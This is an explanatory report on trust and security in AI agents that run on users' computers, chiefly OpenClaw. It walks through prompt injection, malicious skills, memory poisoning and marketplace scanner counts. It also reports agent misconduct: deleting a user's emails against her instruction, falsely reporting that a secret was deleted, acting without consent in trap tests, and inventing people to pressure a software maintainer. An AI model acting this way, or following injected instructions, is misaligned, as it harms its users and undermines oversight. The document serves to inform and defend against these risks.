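# Trust in AI agents that act on a user's computer, and how users decide which agent tools to install

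## What an agent can reach on a user's computer, and whom the user has to trust

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions to complete a user's task. Agents now run on people's own computers, where they open files, run commands, send email and log in to accounts with passwords stored there. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, use the example of fixing a software bug to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot gives the user a correction to inspect, while an agent goes through the project's code, makes the correction, tests it and enters it in the project's records in the user's name, with few chances for the user to step in.

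A user who installs an agent on their computer, or adds a tool to it, lets other people's software act on their behalf. Researchers have only recently begun to study how users decide what to install and whether they decide well, and much of the evidence concerns one program, OpenClaw.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own devices and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025 and first published it as Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and OpenClaw three days later. On 15 February, less than three months after the first commit, it had 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Simon Willison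 (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. At about the same time Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and, as Willison reported, that he planned to hand the project to an independent foundation. By 26 August 2026 OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies that other developers make to change the code), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub account can add, so these figures measure attention and are weak evidence of how many people run the program. Xiaomi and LG have since built their own agents on top of OpenClaw, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish user's account of his first year with the program.

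### One request, step by step

When a user asks an agent to "answer the emails from my landlord", the work is done by a language model and the software around it, called the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including OpenClaw's, and found the same seven parts in each: a loop that alternates between the model and its actions, a connection to the model, a set of tools, a memory, permission rules, a way to run further agents, and a way to add extensions. Some harnesses reduce a part to almost nothing. The smallest has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, which runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A shell command can do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard, so an agent's reach depends little on how sophisticated its harness is.

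The harness first assembles the text that the model will read: the user's message, standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, and a short description of each installed skill. If the user has stored a key (a password that identifies a program to an online service) for a skill, the harness loads it into the running process for the length of the task, according to OpenClaw's guide to skills. Any part of that process can then access the key, even if the landlord's emails have nothing to do with it. The harness then sends the text to the model, which usually runs on its provider's servers, so everything in the text leaves the computer.

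The model replies with a proposed action, such as searching the mailbox for the landlord's name. It only produces text in a format that the harness recognises, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. If the landlord's name isn't in the agent's memory, the model may propose searching the contacts, or looking for a lease in the documents folder.

The harness checks the proposed action against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it, or shows a permission prompt asking the user to allow or refuse it. By default, OpenClaw skips the prompt and runs commands on the user's machine without approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as an intentional choice for an agent with a single trusted operator.

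A tool then carries out the action. An email tool logs in with a stored password or access token, which normally gives it access to the whole mailbox, including any password-reset messages from the user's bank. A shell command can reach every file that the user's account can open. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, lists passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies among the things OpenClaw needs to work as designed, in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. That list fits an assistant that does everything for its owner, but a single task such as replying to a landlord needs only one email thread and perhaps the lease.

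Finally, the harness adds the tool's result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The text now contains both the user's request and the landlord's sentences, and the agent may mistake one of those sentences for an instruction, a failure that engineers call prompt injection. The loop repeats as the model proposes opening the lease to check the notice period and then sending a reply, and the harness passes each proposal to a tool. The reply goes out under the user's name, possibly before the user has read it.

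### Ambient authority

The agent in this example can read the bank's messages and the tax returns in the documents folder, though nobody specifically granted it access to them. It can do so because the user started it, and the operating system lets it do whatever the user may do. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because it runs under the user's account, without a separate grant for each use. Phone apps, by contrast, need permission for certain kinds of access. An Android app, for example, cannot read the contacts until it has requested permission and the owner has agreed.

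The newsletter The AI Bridges retells in *OpenClaw* how, early on, Steinberger accidentally sent his agent a voice message, although he had built no support for audio. The agent worked out the file's format from its header, converted it, and found that the machine had no transcription program installed. It then found a key for OpenAI's services among the environment variables (settings that running programs can read), used it to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription, and answered him. Steinberger was astonished, and no harm resulted. But ambient authority had let the agent use that key for transcription and send his voice to another company, though he had not set it up to do either.

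### Installing a skill is copying a folder

Users extend agents with add-ons. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A plugin is an installable bundle that may hold skills, code or both, but agents use the word differently. In *@SKILLS*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that plugins contain skills in one agent, exist alongside them in another, and are one of seven kinds of extension in a third. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills and eight support MCP, so someone who writes one skill can reach the users of many agents.

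OpenClaw installs a skill by downloading its folder from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace, into the agent's workspace, where the agent finds it in its next session. An extra option makes the skill available to every agent on the machine. The skill has no privileges of its own, but according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), it gains the authority to direct an agent that already has them.

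The researchers examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% read files, 31% write files, 31% send data over the network, and 13% access credentials. These shares do not describe either marketplace as a whole, because the researchers left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and a language model inferred the capabilities by reading each folder. The other skills are not necessarily more limited, since even a folder containing only text can instruct an agent with shell access to run a command.

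A skill's author can list tools in a header at the top of the instructions. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt, and every unlisted tool remains available. A user could easily mistake this list for something like an app's permission screen, which limits what the app can do. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill's folder could do.

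### The people behind the software

Even the reply to the landlord depends on the company that provides the model, the developers of the harness, the developers of any add-ons, and whoever wrote the content the agent reads.

The provider receives the text of every step, including emails, and its model chooses each action. A dishonest provider could keep that text for purposes the user never agreed to, or train the model to steer users towards the provider's own services. Agents can also cause harm by mistake. Ma and colleagues observe that a chatbot that misreads a request gives a poor answer, but an agent that does so can open files the user never meant to expose, use up a paid allowance, or permanently delete work. Such overreach, meaning action beyond what the user asked for, can happen without an attacker. Providers can also change their terms. Xataka reports that Anthropic stopped OpenClaw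 users from running the agent on their Claude subscriptions.

Harness authors write the permission rules and choose the defaults, so their mistakes can undo the user's other precautions. According to Steinberger's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, GitHub listed 1,309 security advisories for the project between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The real faults included login errors, ways around the sandbox (an enforced boundary on what a program can reach) and flaws in how approvals were handled. Many of the other reports were junk, by his account, and the maintainers closed 95 of the 109 that claimed critical severity. The tally depends on what the maintainers count as a fault. They act on a report of prompt injection only if the attack also gets past an access rule, a login or a sandbox. The tally can therefore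 leave out attacks that harm users, such as a stranger's email that gets an agent to forward a tax return.

A malicious contributor could add harmful code to a harness. Outsiders propose thousands of changes to OpenClaw's code, and Vincent Koc, its chief architect, told GitHub that some people duplicated other contributors' proposals to build credibility, because the maintainers had treated a record of accepted changes as a sign of trustworthiness. The harness also includes code from outside libraries, whose authors few users could name. After recent attacks on such libraries, the maintainers reviewed the ones they use and reduced their number. The parties a user has to trust can also overlap. Steinberger now leads a team at OpenAI, which sells models that OpenClaw users can choose and supports the project with computing power.

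An add-on's author can write a skill that tells the agent to send files to a stranger, and the agent may do it with the user's own access. A careless author can do comparable damage with a script that deletes more than it should. OpenClaw's guide advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. This advice is sound for the version the user has read, but the update command can later replace every ClawHub skill in the workspace with its author's newest version.

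Of the people a user has to trust, those who write the content the agent reads are the hardest to choose, because anyone with the user's email address can send some. OpenClaw's developers write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". By default, in most chat apps, an unknown person who messages the agent directly gets a pairing code and the agent does not process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. But pairing does not screen the landlord's email, which the agent fetches with a tool. A hostile landlord could include an instruction to reveal the tenant's bank balance. Even if the landlord is honest, he might mistype the account number for the rent, and an agent with access to the tenant's bank might pay the wrong account.

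### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In this report, trust means a user's willingness to depend on an agent whose actions could harm the user. Reliance is what the user does, such as installing a tool or approving an action. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what the user wants without doing anything harmful. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's trustworthiness.

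A user may think her agent is careless but still approve everything it asks to do because she has no time to check. Her trust is low, but she relies on the agent completely. Neither fact shows whether the agent is trustworthy. It may answer her landlord correctly for a year, or send its first reply to the wrong person. She would seem cautious in a questionnaire and credulous in a log of her clicks, so it matters whether a study in this field measured trust or reliance.

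Security engineers use "trusted" in another sense, to describe a party whose misconduct the software does not try to prevent, regardless of how anyone feels about that party. OpenClaw's developers, for instance, count anyone who can modify the agent's configuration as a trusted operator. A user can give this kind of trust without noticing. Yin and colleagues argue that people forget the skills they have installed because the folders are out of sight and the agent is supposed to use them without being asked.

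In trend's interview *Chancen der KI*, Steinberger said that he gives his agents wide leeway in private life, while at work a second agent supervises each one and makes it justify actions such as sending files. His private agents may be no more reliable than the ones at work.

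## How an agent with system access can harm its user

An agent that can read its user's mail and run commands on their computer can harm them in four ways. An add-on can contain hostile instructions. A stranger can put instructions into an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent can go beyond its task with no attacker involved. The harness can have an ordinary bug that gives an outsider access.

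### A malicious add-on

A skill is mostly text, so an attacker can do a lot of damage with a few persuasive sentences. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines a skill called yahoofinance, published on ClawHub. The skill had no finance functions, but its instructions presented it as a financial data tool that would not work until the user installed a helper program. Windows users had to download and run a file, and Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into the terminal. Either step let the attacker run code on the user's computer.

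OpenClaw loads a skill's instructions into the model's input at the start of a session. The model cannot tell them apart from instructions the user wrote, so it relays the attacker's notice that a component is missing. The user sees a familiar kind of message from an assistant they already rely on. Because the user then runs the program personally, OpenClaw's permission rules never apply. A scanner that examined the skill's folder would also have found no harmful program, since the attacker kept the programs on other websites.

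A skill can also direct the agent without involving the user, who may then see only the result they asked for.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Anyone who can get an agent to read their text can attempt a prompt injection, without the user installing anything. The attack works because models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from others they read, as Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Models can respond differently to the same input, so an email containing an injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

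A user looking at the same page as the agent may not be able to see the instruction. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor hid text in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as a programming guide. Google's coding agent Antigravity read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and sent them out by opening a website the attacker controlled.

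Security engineers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that holds someone's authority, and it is confused when a person without that authority gets the program to use it for them. For example, a hostile landlord cannot open his tenant's messages from the bank, but the tenant's agent can. If he emails the tenant a request for the latest bank message and the agent complies, every security check passes, because the agent gives the mail server the right password and runs under the tenant's own account. Those checks verify that the agent may read the mailbox, but not who prompted it to.

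Prompt injection has already affected users outside the laboratory. Krebs on Security (2026), citing an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort incoming problem reports, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but included an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get the package into Cline's official release. That release installed OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. To the owners, who trusted Cline, it would have looked like a routine update.

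An attacker can sometimes get a user's data from an agent without disguising the request. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, chat access and an unrestricted shell on isolated virtual machines, then invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher, claiming to be in a hurry, asked an agent he did not own for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. After a further request, it also returned the full text of nine emails.

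Another agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When later asked for message texts and summaries, it returned the same email in full, including its fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. The agent had apparently recognised that the first request was suspicious, but not that the email itself was sensitive. Shapira and colleagues also report attacks that failed, including attempts to have agents forge emails. They chose their cases to show that agents can fail in these ways, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents do.

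### Why the landlord can delete what he cannot steal

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting when prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and some way to send data out. His example is an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. Forwarding the messages requires all three conditions, but deleting them doesn't require a way to send data out.

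Suppose the landlord's email contains, below a paragraph about the boiler, an instruction to send him the tenant's latest bank message and delete his earlier emails about the deposit. The tenant could keep private data from the agent by giving it a separate mailbox that holds only correspondence with the landlord. The agent would then have no bank message to send, but it could still delete the deposit emails, which are in that mailbox. Alternatively, the tenant could let the agent read and file messages but prevent it from sending anything or opening web pages. The bank message would then stay on the computer, but the agent could still delete the deposit emails because deleting them doesn't require sending anything out.

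The tenant could instead stop the agent from reading incoming mail and summarise the landlord's letters for it, so that neither of the landlord's instructions would reach it. But an agent with permission to delete messages can still delete the wrong ones by mistake. A user who has blocked theft by dealing with the trifecta therefore still has to consider what the agent could destroy.

Removing an ingredient is also harder than it sounds. An attacker can carry data out through any tool that can load an image from the web or show a link that the user clicks. Willison also points out that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Someone might connect a mailbox one week and a web browser the next, completing the trifecta without either installation looking risky. The rule covers only theft that works by misleading the model. The program that the yahoofinance skill asked people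 to run could have read files and contacted the attacker without any help from the agent.

### What persistent memory adds

In a chatbot without memory, a malicious instruction lasts only until the conversation ends. OpenClaw keeps files on the user's computer that contain facts to remember, a profile of the user and the agent's own operating instructions. Shapira and colleagues note that the agent can rewrite all of these files. A malicious instruction that gets into one of them can return in every later session.

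Palo Alto Networks calls persistent memory a fourth ingredient that makes the other three more dangerous. An attacker can split an instruction into fragments that look harmless on their own, or plant an instruction that has no effect until the agent gains the right tool. The company also found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and add-on output in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry date. Attackers can exploit this by wording an entry as a habit or standing preference of the user, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. If the landlord's email got the agent to note that its user always accepts his proposed rent, an honest-looking letter six months later could be enough to make the agent agree to a new rent.

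*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) shows how little of this a user might notice. The experimenters put four unread emails in an OpenClaw agent's mailbox, including one disguised as a routine note from the owner to himself. Through Discord, the user asked the agent to summarise the important items. The agent wrote the attacker's false information into the user's profile, then summarised only the other three emails. Discord displayed the agent's messages but not its changes to files, so the summary looked complete. This was a successful run chosen as an illustration, so it shows only that the attack can work.

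*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measures how often attacks plant lasting content in an agent's memory or instruction files. The benchmark was built by automated red-teaming, the use of software to search for attacks, and has 30 cases for each type of file. In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 53% to 87% of cases, depending on the file and on which of four models the agent used. The harness mattered at least as much as the model. With GPT-5.4, attacks on the main instruction file succeeded in 70% of cases in OpenClaw but in under 7% in two of the other agents tested. These rates cover only the planting of the content, not how often it leads to harm or how often an ordinary user's agent will meet such an attack.

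### Overreach without an attacker

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to its user, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had let it manage a small test inbox for weeks. It worked well there and, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, gained her trust on small tasks. She then connected it to her real inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, which had no effect, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

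Particle News' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports Yue's explanation that the size of her real inbox triggered context compaction. A model can read only so much text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. She believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. The account rests on her posts and screenshots, but the mechanism is plausible. If she is right, weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox didn't predict the failure because the small inbox never triggered compaction.

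Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. "Confirm before acting" was only part of the text the model read. A rule in the harness that blocked deletion would have held even if the model no longer had that instruction.

Shapira and colleagues saw a different kind of overreach. A researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a password secret, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its entire email setup on the machine, a step the researcher had approved twice. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. False reports of success are a problem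 for anyone who supervises an agent mainly by reading its reports.

The most useful evidence on how often agents act without their user's consent comes from a company that sells one of the agents tested. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) compared Fo, an assistant made by their employer Wajo, with OpenClaw and several models given only basic instructions. The tests took place in a simulated world of businesses and people and included traps, such as a user who says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but has not approved sending it. OpenClaw did something the user had not agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs (26%), compared with 10 of 172 (6%) for Fo. Two of the strongest models with basic instructions did about as badly as OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing so in 43 of 174 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 of 169.

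The designers built these situations to tempt an agent into overreach, so the rates for everyday errands could be much lower. Not every violation was serious. The researchers read the flagged runs and judged 15 of the Claude runs and 27 of the GPT runs to be clear harms. Still, the three results were similar, so overreach is probably not peculiar to OpenClaw. Fo's model also went too far at times. When a user was only complaining about a landlord, it tried to email the landlord, but a check in the harness held the message and asked the user first.

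The most extreme behaviour on record occurred under conditions that ordinary users do not face. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

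The institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had given the agents open internet access. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. The institute found no resulting harm in the real world and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the one-in-twelve figure should not be read as the chance that a home agent will attack a stranger. The result is still relevant to home agents because nobody had told these agents to deceive anyone. They used deception to pursue the goal they had been given, in some runs even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

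### Ordinary flaws in the harness

A harness also has ordinary software bugs, and an attacker who exploits one may not have to influence the model at all. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on 30 January 2026 OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation when the user clicked a link or visited a malicious site. OpenClaw's control page then connected to an address contained in the link and sent it the token (a stored credential) that gives access to the agent. The attacker could use the token to change the sandbox settings and run commands, while the user saw at most a page loading. According to the advisory that GitLab reproduces, even an installation that accepted connections only from the user's own machine was vulnerable, because the user's browser made the connection from that machine.

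Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports a total of 602 by 15 May. Of the 470, 121 concerned the gateway, which connects the chat apps, the model and the tools, and 54 of those were of high or critical severity. Another 119 concerned the connections to chat apps, and 77 concerned the rules that decide which commands may run. Many of those rules identified a command by its spelling, so an attacker could get past them by writing the same command differently.

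Some of the bugs defeated precautions that careful users had taken. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people whose messages the agent will accept. In Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, the software checked that list against each sender's display name as well as their permanent account ID, so anyone could change their display name to "alice" and be treated as Alice. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this kind of error across different chat apps. For Telegram, matching by username was an intended feature, and the project's automated tests had confirmed that it worked. The researchers attribute the repeated error to the way the project grew, with each chat connection having its own code for checking identity.

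Only 11 of the 470 advisories, about 2%, concerned the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. The maintainers' narrow definition of a fault leaves out attacks like the landlord's email, so the low count doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor danger. An advisory records the discovery of a vulnerability rather than an attack, and in most cases the discovery came before anyone is known to have exploited it.

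### How much users have actually lost

There is no reliable count of people who have lost money, data or files because of an agent, and most of the large numbers in circulation measure something else. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, including over 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws. These figures do not show how many installations were broken into. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* states that badly configured installations and unvetted skills have exposed millions of records, including private messages and passwords. That is closer to a measure of loss, but exposed records are not necessarily stolen, and Trend Micro sells protection against these risks.

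Users' own accounts are inconclusive evidence of harm. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their use of OpenClaw. The agent had supported what the user cared about in 10.7% of posts that reported exposure to risk as an outcome, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well a task went. The low figure is not surprising, because people who write about a risk are rarely pleased with it. A user can also report a risk without having lost anything.

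That leaves a handful of well-described cases. Yue says she lost her emails. The attack on Cline put unwanted software on thousands of systems, though Krebs on Security does not say what the intruder did with them. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a copy of the public record on the one-click flaw, did not list it among vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which is only mildly reassuring. Willison's long list of prompt injections against commercial products consists largely of researchers' reports, and the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws.

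The known cases are probably not typical. Yue noticed at once because she could see her messages disappearing. A thief who uses someone's agent has valid passwords and works through the agent's normal connections, and Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warns that the traffic looks ordinary. An intruder who controls the agent can also filter the messages its owner sees. Such thefts may therefore be under-reported, but the available evidence isn't enough to estimate their number.

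## How common malicious add-ons are, and what marketplace checks catch

Malicious skills are easier to count than victims, because marketplaces are public and anyone can download and examine the skills. Even so, the rates researchers published in 2026 range from about one skill in 600 to one in eight. The researchers looked for different things in different collections of skills.

A vulnerable skill contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a script that leaves a password readable, though its author may have meant no harm. A suspicious skill has features that do not fit its stated purpose, such as a weather skill that asks for stored passwords. A skill is confirmed malicious once someone traces what it does and finds that it attacks the user. Many studies also call a skill malicious because a program scored it high enough, which is weaker evidence than tracing what the skill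 does.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi (2026), a company that sells security products, found the highest share of malicious add-ons. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked every finding himself. The audit found 341 malicious skills (12%), of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The Hacker News reported the audit in February 2026.

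The ClawHavoc skills worked like the yahoofinance skill: they showed a notice that the user had to install a missing component first. On a Mac, the component was Atomic Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers rent it to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, the component recorded the user's keystrokes.

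The attackers published nearly the same skill under hundreds of names. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 51 as finance or social media tools. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's installer, to catch people who mistyped it.

The remaining six skills used other methods. Three asked the user to install a fake login tool. Two searched a betting site as promised, but the search also gave the attacker control of the computer. The last, a supposed weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its keys and sent the contents to a website.

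Without ClawHavoc, the audit would have found six malicious skills among about 2,500, or one in 420. The 12% figure therefore describes ClawHub while someone was uploading malware in bulk, and is a poor guide to other times. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or under 8%. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners. Koi also promotes its own scanning skill in its post.

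Other counts from the same weeks probably include many of the same skills, so adding the totals together would count those skills twice. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs at once, reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, a single account had published more than 300 of them, under names such as Yahoo Finance and Google Workspace that also appear in Koi's list.

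### Why the counts differ

Pandey and colleagues summarise two larger studies by Liu and colleagues. In one, software analysed 31,132 skills without running them. About one skill in four contained a vulnerability pattern, and one in twenty showed signs of malicious intent. Treating the first figure as the share of malicious skills would overstate that share fivefold.

In their other study, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, selected 4,287 that looked suspicious, and ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of all the skills collected. This is a minimum, because they never ran the other 94,000 and a malicious skill may do nothing harmful during a test. The one-in-twenty figure could be too high or too low, because software that reads a skill can raise false alarms and miss attacks.

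Pandey and colleagues reached a similar figure, 5.4%, in their own sample of 6,309 skills, judging 206 malicious and 132 suspicious. They call the agreement weak evidence. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which a security tester might want and do not necessarily attack the person who installs them. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, only 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Their scanner is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement exactly.

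*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also reports 206 malicious skills, but out of 67,453, so the share is about a tenth of what Pandey and colleagues found. The matching count is a coincidence. Koc and colleagues used ClawHub's own automated verdicts from 31 May 2026, which labeled another 25,504 skills (38%) "suspicious". Some of these may be skills that Pandey and colleagues would call malicious. ClawHub also removes skills it judges malicious, so a count from a single day can miss those already taken down. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of ClawHub's scanners. They warn against using their data to estimate how common malicious skills are.

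*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), by the security company Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, and 13.4% of the skills had at least one security problem that Snyk rated critical. ESET, another security company, examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The 900,000 may include some skills more than once, because 28% of the 60,000 in an earlier ESET count were updates to existing skills.

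Some large figures cannot be used to calculate the share of skills that are malicious. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count from the security company Acronis but gives no total to compare it with. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, gives a figure of 35,878, which is the number of skills the company analysed, not the number it found to be malicious.

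The table sets out the counts of malicious skills that do have a total. An asterisk marks a company that sells security products.

| Source | Date | Skills examined | Basis for "malicious" | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi* | Early February 2026 | 2,857 | Audit, with a researcher checking each finding | 341 (12%) |
| Koi* | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Continued scanning | 824 (under 8%) |
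| Liu and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 | Software reading for signs of intent | About 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380, of which 4,287 run | Harmful behaviour in a test | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk* | Early 2026 | 3,984 | Confirmed payloads | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | ClawHub's automated verdict | 206 (0.3%) |
| ESET*, as reported by Expert Insights | First half of 2026 | About 900,000 | The company's own analysis | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
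| Pandey and colleagues | July and August 2026 | 6,309 | Score from a language model | 206 (3.3%) |

Apart from Koi's, the estimates lie between about 0.2% and 5%, and the higher ones depend on automated judgments of an author's intent. None of them measures a particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because they count each listing once, however many users it has. When Pandey and colleagues compared skills by popularity, 4.6% of the least downloaded skills in their ClawHub sample showed signs of a threat, compared with 2.0% of the most downloaded. On skillsmp, which displays stars instead of downloads, the more popular skills were no safer.

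### What ClawHub's scanners inspect

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began scanning every skill on its site. The Decoder reported in February that ClawHub approved skills that looked harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones, and rescanned every skill daily. By May, ClawHub was using three kinds of scanner.

VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus programs on the files in a skill's folder and checks web addresses against lists of known threats. It recognises known malware well, but it cannot determine whether a calendar skill needs to read the user's bank statements. A static analyser searches the folder's text and code for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files or passwords in plain text, but cannot determine whether the user would want those files deleted. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines such rules with a language model that checks the instructions for signs that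 the skill takes more authority than it needs or hides what it does. It may miss malware in a bundled program. None of the three fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill.

A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then uses the three results and information about the publisher to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. It rated 62% of skills clean in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues studied.

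The three scanners seldom flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged were at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

That last figure overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, almost half the marketplace, while VirusTotal flagged 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 16%. Comparing VirusTotal with the static analyser is more informative, because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They had only 586 in common, about one in nine of those VirusTotal flagged.

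The difference in what the scanners inspect matters most for the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14, so a marketplace that relied on SkillSpector alone would have passed more than nine in ten. For 50 of the skills, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawHub's model reached its verdict from the publisher's background and other records. ClawHub's final verdicts also come from a language model, so these numbers can't establish which scanner is right.

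Individual cases show why a verdict needs interpretation. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score, 100, to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to their computer using a login already stored there. ClawHub still rated the skill clean because it does this openly and the user presumably wants the notes. A skill for controlling a Roku device received a "suspicious" rating even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill could also accept commands through Telegram, which its description did not make clear. ClawHub rated a third skill malicious because it advertised ways to get past websites' checks for automated visitors. The skill might have caused trouble for those websites without harming the person who installed it.

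### How much a clean scan reduces the risk

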